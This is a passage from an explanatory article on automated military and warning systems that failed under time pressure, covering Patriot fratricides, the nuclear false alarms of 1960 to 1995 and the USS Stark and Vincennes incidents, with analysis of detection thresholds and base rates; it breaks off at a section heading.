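# What automated systems have done wrong under extreme time pressure

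## Why speed leads people to hand decisions to machines

Armed forces and financial markets use automated systems for decisions that must be made before a person can check the facts. When a radar network reports incoming missiles, a government has minutes to decide whether to believe the report. A warship's computers track an aircraft that may be attacking. Trading programs buy and sell in thousandths of a second. In each setting, a machine detects something, classifies it, and recommends or carries out a response. A person keeps some share of the decision, sometimes a very small one.

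Some of these arrangements have failed with serious consequences. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes, which had one of the most advanced air-defence computers at sea, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. In the 2003 Iraq war, crews operating the US Army's ground-based Patriot air and missile defence system shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, while trading programs passed contracts back and forth. More recently, armed forces have added AI decision support, which is machine-learning software that sorts data, flags objects or recommends actions while a person formally decides. People still disagree about how much of the older experience applies to it.

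### The decision window

The decision window is the time between the first sign of a possible threat and the last moment at which acting, or stopping the machine, can still make a difference. It is shorter than the threat's flight time, which MIT OpenCourseWare course slides on the Patriot (2004) give as six to seven minutes for one Iraqi missile, the Al Hussein, and three to four for another, the Al Samoud. In that time the radar must find the missile, the computer must classify the track (the system's running record of one detected object, with its position, speed and presumed identity), and the interceptor must fly to its target. This may leave the crew very little time. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, puts it at ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The crew that fired on the British jet had about a minute, so the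 figure depends on the engagement and on when one starts counting.

| Setting | The window closes when | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missile warning | warheads land, or a launch in reply is no longer possible | minutes, at most about 30 |
| Ship's air defence | the aircraft is close enough to strike | a few minutes |
| Patriot battery | an interceptor can no longer reach the target, or can no longer be stopped | ten seconds to about a minute |
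| Electronic market | the order has traded, or the fall has spread to other markets | milliseconds for one order, minutes for a crash |

A check also takes time. An officer can telephone another headquarters, compare a second radar or query the aircraft by radio, but each of these may take longer than the time available. The number of threats matters as much as their speed. If, hypothetically, ten missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs twenty seconds for each, the operator can handle only three. Operators who intervene too much can therefore also lose the battle. Even critics of automation acknowledge this problem in a saturation attack, which is one large enough to overwhelm the defenders. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) looks back with growing pessimism on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with the Patriot, but still concludes that such an attack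 requires near-autonomous operation.

A computer processes evidence faster than a person does, but it works only with the evidence that its sensors and data links supply. If the decisive fact is somewhere else, such as in an airline timetable or with a controller on another radio channel, a faster computer will reach the wrong answer sooner. An independent check would help, using a second source of information that does not share the component or assumption that may have failed, but there is often no time for one.

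### What happens if the operator does nothing

The Patriot missile system has both semi-automatic and automatic modes, which Hawley distinguishes by what happens if the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes an action and doesn't fire until the operator approves it. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it in time.

The Pentagon's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) draws a similar distinction. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further input, but operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Academic writers more often speak of a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop", which correspond roughly to those two categories, according to Just Security's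 *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The same article shows that a weapon's mode depends partly on the user's choice, not only on what the machine can do. The Altius, a drone made by the US defence company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack.

Automatic mode usually comes with supervisory control, in which the machine does the work and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. The person has almost nothing to do until a critical moment, when the outcome depends on them. A US general whose command had to deal with the Patriot shootings of 2003 described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Supervisors are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or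 to miss what the machine does not flag. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whichever mode is selected. The formal mode therefore sets an upper limit on human control, and how much control people exercise within it depends on their training, their displays and the seconds available.

Cummings, drawing on earlier research, recommends full automation for rigid tasks where the system is unlikely to fail, and advises against high levels of automation where conditions keep changing. Air defence includes both kinds of task. Steering an interceptor towards a missile is a physics problem with a fairly stable solution. Deciding whether a blip is a missile, a friendly jet or an airliner depends on a war that changes from day to day. Programs that make this decision are brittle, meaning they fail in situations their designers did not foresee.

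### Imposed and chosen time pressure

Time pressure can be imposed from outside, as by an incoming missile, or chosen by an organisation that wants to act faster than a rival or get through more cases. The remedies differ, because a crew under missile attack cannot get more time, and without the machine's help it may have no defence. An organisation that has chosen its pace can slow down, though it would give up some of the speed or output it wanted.

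The US Department of Defense normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its use in the field. It waives that review for operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they target objects and not people. In these cases, the attacker imposes the time pressure. Commanders can also choose to speed up decisions to act faster than the enemy, even when they are not under attack. Sellers of newer systems promote this kind of speed. Just Security cites Scale AI, which promises armed forces "decision advantage at every echelon of command" from AI agents that plan and carry out several steps in a row.

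In many real cases, time pressure is partly imposed and partly chosen. A trading firm that slows down alone loses business to faster firms, so the pressure feels imposed on it. But the market as a whole has chosen its speed, and an exchange can change that speed by rule. Nuclear warning is somewhat similar. Physics sets the missile's flight time, but a government has to decide within that time only if it plans to launch before the warheads land. A government confident that enough of its weapons would survive could wait until after they land to decide.

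### Two opposite errors

A defender can mistake an airliner for a threat and shoot it down, or miss a real threat and let a missile through. A distracted operator is more likely to miss a real threat in semi-automatic mode, and to let the system fire on a false one in automatic mode.

The standard tool for analysing this is signal detection theory, which *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) applies to alarms that advise people. Suppose a system scores every object by how threatening it looks. Harmless objects mostly score low and real threats mostly score high, but the two groups overlap, because a friendly jet descending towards a battery can look much like an attacker. The designer has to pick a threshold above which the system raises an alarm.

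In an invented example, the scores of harmless objects follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of threats a bell curve centred on 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.5 catches about 93 per cent of threats and raises a false alarm on about 7 per cent of harmless objects. Raising the threshold to 2.5 cuts false alarms to 0.6 per cent, but the system then misses nearly a third of threats. Lowering it to 0.5 cuts missed threats to less than 1 per cent, but almost a third of harmless objects then set off an alarm. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Only better evidence, which moves the two curves further apart, can reduce both, and it usually takes time to gather.

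Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms, but it may not reduce detection at a steady rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) mathematically models systems that flag people by counting suspicious attributes. In its model, detection stays near its maximum until the threshold passes the number of attributes that a true target typically shows, then falls exponentially. A designer who has cut false alarms several times without visible harm may therefore be close to the point where the next cut sharply reduces detection.

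Refusing to fire can also lead to deaths. The Department of Defense directive asks designers to minimise unintended engagements, but adds that this does not mean never engaging a target. Whoever sets the threshold for firing is therefore weighing, knowingly or not, the deaths caused by firing wrongly against those caused by failing to fire.

### How likely an alarm is to be true

Even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms if real threats are rare. The share of all observed objects or events that really are threats is the base rate, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects it with the chance that an alarm is true:

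$$P(\text{threat} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

The left-hand side is the probability of a threat, given an alarm. On the right, $b$ is the base rate, $s$ is the probability that a real threat sets off the alarm, and $f$ is the probability that a harmless object does. The numerator counts true alarms, and the denominator counts all alarms. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) makes the same calculation for radar and argues that the result is more useful to the user than the detection probability usually quoted. The detection probability $s$ assumes that a target is present, which a crew looking at an alarm does not know.

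According to *Patriot System Performance* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in thirty days of the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or single flights, in the same period. Counting each sortie and each missile as one object, the share of objects that are missiles, $b$, is about 0.0002. If the system recognised every missile and mistook only one sortie in a thousand for a threat, it would raise nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so an alarm would have an 18 per cent chance of being true. With one mistake in ten thousand, the chance would rise to 69 per cent.

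Patriot crews fired on two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties, but those two made up nearly a fifth of the eleven engagements. Counting by sorties also somewhat understates the difficulty of the task, because many of the 60 batteries in the field could observe the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations in the millions. At that scale, even a very small probability of failure per observation can lead to the loss of an aircraft.

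As a rule of thumb, when threats are rare and the system catches most of them, an alarm is more likely true than false only if the false-alarm rate $f$ is below the base rate $b$. The same machine at the same setting can therefore be trustworthy in one war and dangerous in another. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks, where $b$ is high, but was poorly suited to a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. For nuclear warning, nobody can estimate $b$ from experience, because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. Every alarm of one has been false, but this does not prove that the next will be.

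The base rate also bears on where the threshold belongs. Write $C_F$ for the cost of acting on a false threat and $C_M$ for the cost of missing a real one. Acting is the better bet when the evidence $x$ satisfies

$$\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} > \frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

where $f_1(x)$ is how probable that evidence would be from a real threat and $f_0(x)$ how probable it would be from a harmless object. With the figures of 2003 and equal costs, the evidence would have to be about 4,600 times likelier to come from a missile than from an aircraft. If a missed missile is a hundred times worse than a lost aircraft, 46 times is enough. Rare threats argue for caution and terrible ones for haste, and a nuclear attack is both.

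### How the cases were chosen, and what they cannot show

In each of the following cases, a machine classified something, recommended something or acted when there was too little time for a full check. An official inquiry examined each event, or other strong documentation exists. This selection favours countries that publish their inquiries, and even those countries publish selectively. For example, the Defense Science Board released a summary of its Patriot findings but kept the complete report secret.

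The available records also favour disasters. An air-defence crew that correctly holds fire rarely gets an inquiry, and near misses often survive only as anecdotes. A list of failures cannot show how often such systems fail without the total number of engagements. Ten wrongful shootings would be an error rate of 10 per cent in a hundred engagements, but 0.01 per cent in a hundred thousand. The Patriot record of 2003 is unusual in including both successes and failures, but it covers only eleven engagements, two of them errors. If these are treated as a random sample, they are compatible with a long-run error rate of anything from about 2 to about 50 per cent.

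Such a list also cannot show that people alone would do better. That would require a comparison with crews who faced the same threats without the machine, and crews can hardly defend against ballistic missiles manually. People also make these mistakes with little help from computers. In 1983 a Soviet fighter pilot, on orders from ground commanders, shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 and killed 269 people.

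Detailed inquiries are better evidence about how a failure unfolds and whether it recurs after a repair. Hawley similarly argues that specialists in how people work with machines can predict the kinds of error well but are very bad at predicting when errors will happen and how many there will be.

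## False missile alarms, 1960 to 1995

The United States has released an unusually full record of several of its false missile alarms, including what Defense Secretary Harold Brown privately told President Jimmy Carter. Much less evidence exists on the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian alarm of 1995, and most of it comes from what participants said afterwards.

### Sensors, command posts and levels of alert

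After two false alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how satellites looked for the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars then tracked the missile. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, so a patch of heat that resembles a rocket plume will not normally produce a radar track as well. Land-based Soviet missiles would take about 30 minutes to arrive, but missiles from submarines could take far less. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), one 1960s system would have given three to seven minutes' warning of a submarine attack.

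The data went to four command posts. The main one belonged to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organisation inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The others were the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers. The satellites sent data directly to all four, as did the newest radars watching for submarine-launched missiles. The remaining radars reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and sent on the results. An officer in Nebraska who received a NORAD report of land-based missiles could check it against satellite data, but not against direct radar data.

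This design protects well against a fault in one sensor and poorly against a fault further down the line. Suppose officers believe a warning only if both kinds of sensor appear to confirm it. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the chances that the satellites and the radars falsely indicate an attack in a given hour, and $c$ is the chance that some component after both of them does so, then roughly

$$P(\text{false warning}) \approx f_1 f_2 + c$$

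If two sensors each had a hypothetical one in 10,000 chance of giving a false warning in any hour, and their errors were independent, the chance of both doing so in the same hour would be one in 100 million. A shared component that failed once in a million hours and triggered both sensors would then cause about 99 per cent of the false warnings that came from both at once.

When something looked like a launch, duty officers at the four posts discussed it in a missile display conference. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate threats. If the NORAD commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began protective steps, such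 as preparing airborne command posts for take-off. Four of these took place in the same eighteen months. The last level, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to send crews to their bombers on any indication of an attack, without waiting for a conference. Brown explained why to Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980). In the 1950s and 1960s, some nuclear-armed bombers had always been in the air. Better warning let the air force keep them on the ground, but they could survive there only if crews reacted to every warning, however unlikely it later turned out to be. Starting an engine is easy to undo, unlike launching a missile, so the threshold for starting engines could be low even though the threshold for a launch was very high.

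### The moon over Norway, 1960

On 5 October 1960 a new radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the reported certainty as 99.9 per cent. The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. A radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return, far longer than it would take with any missile, but the system still classified the echoes as missiles. Its designers had built it to find objects coming over the horizon and had not allowed for the moon.

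According to *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, from the popular history site Today I Found Out, a senior NORAD officer named Slemon asked the command's intelligence chief where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York. Slemon reasoned that the Soviets would not launch a massive strike on their own leader, and called off the alert. *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, from Gulf News, adds that the report had pushed NORAD to its highest alert level. The National Security Archive says only that officers quickly understood the report to be false. It is unclear how many minutes that took.

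Slemon's question was about the base rate, the likelihood of an attack before the alarm, which the radar could not measure. Suppose the 99.9 per cent meant that such echoes were about a thousand times more likely during an attack than at other times. If the chance of an attack at that moment was one in a million before the alarm, it was still only about one in a thousand afterwards, even before taking Khrushchev's whereabouts into account.

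### Test data on live screens, 1979

By the late 1970s officers could usually use a second sensor to tell whether a warning was real. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, kept notes on several cases. Odom (1978) recorded in *Daily Report Item* that a threat assessment conference in June 1978 lasted seven minutes, until NORAD found a computer error at one radar site. The radar was near the end of the warning sequence and no earlier sensor had detected anything, so an attack was improbable from the start.

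*SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes a closer call on 3 October 1979. One of three West Coast radars indicated, with high confidence, a submarine missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules required the Pentagon duty officer to open a higher-level call to Brown, Brzezinski and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He departed from the rules and held back because no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted time of impact passed. Hart and Goldwater later identified the object as a rocket body about to fall out of orbit, so the officer had been right to hold back.

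On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live screens. It was hard to recognize as false because programmers had built the simulation to resemble a real attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive rejects that explanation and says engineers were testing software on NORAD's working computers when the simulated attack somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received one because of a lack of funds.

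Brown's report to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm*, gives the timing. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, and its staff did not immediately recognise them as false. Within 60 seconds, officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars feeding them directly were working normally and showed no attack. A threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert, but Gulf News, citing the New York Times, reports that missile bases were on "low level alert".

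The best-known story about the alarm of 9 November 1979 may instead describe the one on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive gives the November date, but Gates heard the story second-hand and published it years later, and the hour and the repeated 2s fit the June alarm at least as well.

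### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to confirm that the lines were working. It used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A small computer assembled this message after NORAD's main computers finished their analysis. In the spring of 1980, a chip in the small computer, reportedly worth 46 cents, began to fail. It randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s, in different places for different recipients, so a count of 000 could arrive as 002 or 200.

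Error checks should have caught this. The Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, explains that the system removed and restored simple checks as messages passed from one component to the next. Each check is a number calculated from the contents of a message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether the results match. If one component changes the contents and the next calculates a new check, the false message carries a valid check. NORAD's staff could not catch the error either, because their screens received the data by another route and never showed the false missiles, and they could not see what they were sending to everyone else. Brown thought correcting any of these three faults (the chip, the checks or the missing monitor) would have prevented the alarms or ended them sooner.

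The fault first appeared on 28 May. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), displays in Nebraska showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and displays in Maryland showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised an alert, and NORAD began an investigation. On 3 June the false figures lasted much longer. The table combines information from that memorandum and the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, a chronology NORAD drew up in July 1980.

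| Minutes after first false display | What happened on 3 June |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | Bomber and tanker crews go to their aircraft and start engines |
| 6 | The same screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon opens a missile display conference |
| about 15 | NORAD judges the information false |
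| about 24 | The Pentagon moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Officers had good grounds for doubt almost at once. According to Hart and Goldwater, the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce, and the command posts had different figures. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 land-based missiles that had all supposedly landed already. Brown suggested telling the public that the right people recognised the alarm as false within two or three minutes. That may well be true, but the alert lasted another half hour. Strategic Air Command's crews shut down their engines fairly soon but stayed in their aircraft until the alert ended.

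The official accounts disagree about why the incident continued. According to Hart and Goldwater, everyone already knew the data were wrong, and the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure that all parties knew there was no threat. Brown's memorandum describes an ordinary escalation, in which the false numbers kept coming and the Pentagon asked NORAD for an assessment. A threat assessment conference automatically triggered other actions. The Pacific aircraft took off because one had been convened, about ten minutes after NORAD had judged the data false. The fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated adds that the president's command aircraft near Washington had taxied into position for take-off before a senior officer stopped it. Hart and Goldwater do not mention this.

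NORAD added a software trap to catch any repetition, but it failed on 6 June. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's 6 and the reserve centre's 2,020. Crews started their engines again, although the system had shown false missiles only three days earlier. This time NORAD rejected the warning in about three and a half minutes, and the display conference ended almost immediately. Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for another 13 minutes.

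The records conflict here too. Hart and Goldwater say that NORAD was deliberately running its computers as it had on 3 June to try to reproduce the error, but Brown told Carter only that the fix had not worked. Hart and Goldwater put the first false display at 3.38 in the afternoon, while NORAD's chronology puts it at 49 minutes past the hour. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, lists a threat assessment conference that day. That is probably a mistake, because a White House memorandum written the same afternoon, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says that the alarm stayed below that level.

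The cause is less settled than the story of the 46-cent chip suggests. Investigators were almost certain which chip had failed, but Brown reported in July that NORAD could not get it to fail again. In August investigators still did not know what had physically gone wrong inside it. A chip that writes 2s also doesn't obviously explain why one screen showed 9,000 missiles in May or why another showed 6 in June.

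### Repairs, and what the auditors still found

NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and the command posts kept a telephone line permanently open so that an officer could correct a false display by voice. NORAD also removed the missile count from the line-check message. An alarm now sounded at NORAD whenever a real warning went out, and the crew could see what the other posts were receiving. Strategic Air Command's duty officer received new instructions to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

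Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check to the messages. A simple parity check tests whether the number of 1s in a block of data is odd or even, so two wrong bits can cancel out. A cyclic redundancy check treats the message as a long polynomial, divides it by a fixed one and sends the remainder with the message. This catches many more errors, including runs of adjacent ones. Brown was still waiting for the check in August, when he told Carter that some false messages would very probably have reached the screens if the main computer had been in use that day and the chip had failed again. The system contained 552 circuit boards of broadly similar, commercial quality.

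After the 1979 alarm, Brown told Carter that a ban on connecting test computers without warning had eliminated the risk of a repeat. The air force then also built a separate test facility, which it had earlier declined to fund, for $16 million. GAO concluded in 1981 that this type of false alert should not recur, and no later one from test data is on record. Neither measure addressed the communications fault that caused the next alarm, seven months after the 1979 one.

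GAO was much less satisfied with the computers. The Joint Chiefs and the air force had required NORAD in 1970 to use standard military machines, which were not designed for real-time work. The programme was $80 million to $100 million over budget and years late, and Cheyenne Mountain still had no uninterruptible power supply. Hart and Goldwater had blamed slow purchasing rules, complaining that missile-warning computers were bought under the same rules as payroll computers. GAO found no evidence for this and blamed scattered management and the choice of machine.

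Bowsher (1985), the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the 1979 and 1980 alarms, but that false events had continued. He also reported that NORAD and the other command posts still processed data differently, so they could reach different assessments from the same input. The air force had recognised this problem in 1980 and had resolved about half of the differences. Such disagreements come from the software and add no information about what is in the sky, so they are not a useful independent check. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) warned that they could cause momentary confusion about the size of an attack. It also found that NORAD was making its own spare parts for computers the manufacturer no longer supported. Their replacement, promised for 1987, had been delayed to between 1989 and 1992. By July 1989, according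 to GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989), no phase of the five modernisation programmes was in operation.

### The Soviet and Russian alarms, 1983 and 1995

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on night duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from a new satellite network. The system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. In an account posted by the National Security Archive, Petrov recalls a siren and a red screen with the word "launch" on it. He reported a malfunction because he thought a country that started a nuclear war with only five missiles would be inviting its own destruction.

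Petrov also distrusted the new satellites. The ground radars, which could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, never confirmed an attack. By his own later account, he could not be sure for about 23 minutes. The usual explanation is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket plumes. In principle, the radars should have provided an independent check on the satellites, as on the American side, but Petrov had to report before they could do so.

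Petrov had no authority over missiles, so his superiors and the political leadership would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore overstates his role when it says that only his doubts stopped a retaliatory launch. But they would have had very little time to decide, relying on his report in a year of high tension. A US intelligence review described in the same article concluded that American actions in 1983 may have put relations on "a hair trigger".

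During the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system for retaliating after a strike that had killed the leadership. According to the National Security Archive, if contact with the leaders was lost and sensors detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missile force.

The 1995 alarm involved no malfunction. On 25 January, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights, and a Russian early-warning radar detected it. The radar crew could not rule out a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, which could have helped the crew identify the rocket, but the notice had not reached them. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which links the president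 to the military command, for the first time. Further tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and the alarm ended within minutes. Specialists still dispute how seriously anyone in Moscow took it.

### Safeguards or luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in a real sense "the total system worked properly" in June 1980, because people had correctly judged what the machines got wrong. Brown also credited "human safeguards" and proposed telling the press that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable step. American officials now also cite human safeguards when discussing AI and nuclear weapons. Privately, Brown told Carter on 7 June that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation very serious. He also wanted to make the repairs with as little publicity as possible. Bowsher later said that US forces had come "uncomfortably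 close to premature reactions".

Solid evidence supports the reassuring view. In 1979 and 1980, officers checked the direct sensor feeds, which contradicted the false displays within a minute or so. No American alarm of those years reached the level at which the president would have joined the conference call. The early steps crews took were reversible.

Critics reply that the circumstances were favourable. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes some of the scepticism about the November 1979 alarm to low tension between the United States and the Soviet Union. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who sees such failures as normal in complex systems, argues that a crisis or a coinciding Soviet missile test might have led more nervous officers to launch bombers. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, worried about the option to launch while under attack, which the United States adopted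 in the late 1970s. He thought it weakened the safeguard of first confirming that an attack was real.

Some of the false alarms came at tense times, so political calm alone cannot explain why none led to a launch. The June 1980 alarms followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Petrov's came three and a half weeks after the Korean airliner was shot down. But neither supposed attack looked realistic, because the missile counts in June 1980 kept changing and Petrov's system showed far too few missiles. The November 1979 alarm did look realistic, but it came when there was no crisis. None of the well-documented alarms combined a convincing false attack with a serious confrontation, which is the case where it would be most useful to know how people behave. Petrov also reasoned that a real attack would involve many more missiles, which would have been little help if a real attack had begun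 with only a few.

The alarms also do not show how the two sides' systems might have affected each other. Reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing for take-off and raise their own alert, which American sensors would then pick up. That would be a feedback loop, in which one system's action triggers a response from another that amplifies the original action. A US official would say only that he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already written to Carter after the 1979 alarm that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as propaganda. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviets had reason to worry and was disturbed by his own government's complacency.

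Safeguards against false alarms can also hinder the response to a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers who had coped well with stray data could have recognised a real attack that followed it, and Brown was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a true one. The new instruction to compare sources before alerting the bombers made a false scramble less likely, but it would delay the alert by some seconds in a real attack.

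The false alarms of 1960, 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 are too few to give a precise estimate of how likely such an alarm was to end in disaster. If they count as five comparable trials, the fact that none did is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a chance as high as 45 per cent each time. Counting instead the 147 possible threats that American officers evaluated in 1979 and early 1980 lowers the limit to about 2 per cent, but most of those were Soviet tests or unusual heat sources that never looked much like an attack. The record may also understate the risk, because a nuclear exchange might have left no one to investigate the alarm that caused it.

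## The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, although the data on their screens was correct. The officers who dealt with the false missile alarms had worked out that their data was wrong.

### USS Stark and the revised rules

Fourteen months earlier, another American crew had made the opposite error. During the war between Iran and Iraq, both sides attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, and US warships patrolled there. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the US frigate Stark with two Exocet missiles. According to Hunt and Arevalo (2022) of the Navy's history office, the attack killed 37 sailors and wounded 21. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Iraqi pilot believed the ship was inside a zone where Iraq treated every vessel as hostile, but that American tracking data put it 10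 to 15 nautical miles outside.

A US radar plane alerted Stark to the jet at eight in the evening, more than an hour before the first missile hit, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, reconstructs the last minutes. When the jet was 43 nautical miles away, an operator noticed that its fire-control radar had locked on to the ship and asked permission to send a warning. The officer in charge told him to wait, because the jet might turn away. The jet fired at 22.5 miles and again at 15, and the crew broadcast its first warning at about 12. The crew never fired to defend the ship. The Navy reprimanded the captain and the weapons officer, and both left the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

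Commanders then revised the rules of engagement, which set out when a crew may fire. The main source for the new rules, and for most of what follows, is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). It combines Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report with review comments by General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe wrote that the revised rules stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. Captains still had to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile, unless it showed hostile intent, so a captain who inferred intent from an aircraft's behaviour did not have to know what it was.

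In signal detection terms, the new rules lowered the threshold for firing, which made a wrongful shooting more likely. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the factors in the decision to fire on Flight 655.

### What Aegis did and what it left to people

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that could follow several hundred objects at once. Its radar detected an aircraft, and its computers gave the track a number, calculated its course, speed and altitude, and exchanged this information with other ships over a data link. Four large screens in the combat information centre showed the tracks as symbols but could not show altitude as it changed. An operator could select a symbol to read the aircraft's figures on a small text display at his console.

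Aegis measured an aircraft's position and movement, but the crew had to infer what it was from IFF replies, radar emissions, airline timetables, answers to radio calls and the way it flew. Operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to recognise aircraft types. Aegis was in effect operating in semi-automatic mode, since no missile could launch until the captain turned a key.

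The regional command had ordered crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Aegis had an automatic rule for assigning such labels, but it covered only extremely fast objects above 55,000 feet. An operator labeled the airliner by hand.

This order took no account of the base rate. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. Fogarty counted ten civilian departures scheduled for that day, although they share six flight numbers, so some may be legs of one flight. Iranian F-14 fighters had flown one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days, and in early June pairs of fighters had flown about two a day. On an ordinary day, then, a departing aircraft was more likely to be an airliner than a fighter. A sea battle made a fighter more likely than usual, since eleven Iranian F-4 fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during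 one in April. The airliner's 27-minute delay also made it look more suspicious, because it moved the departure to only about a quarter of an hour before the time the F-14 patrol had begun on the two previous days.

### Seven minutes

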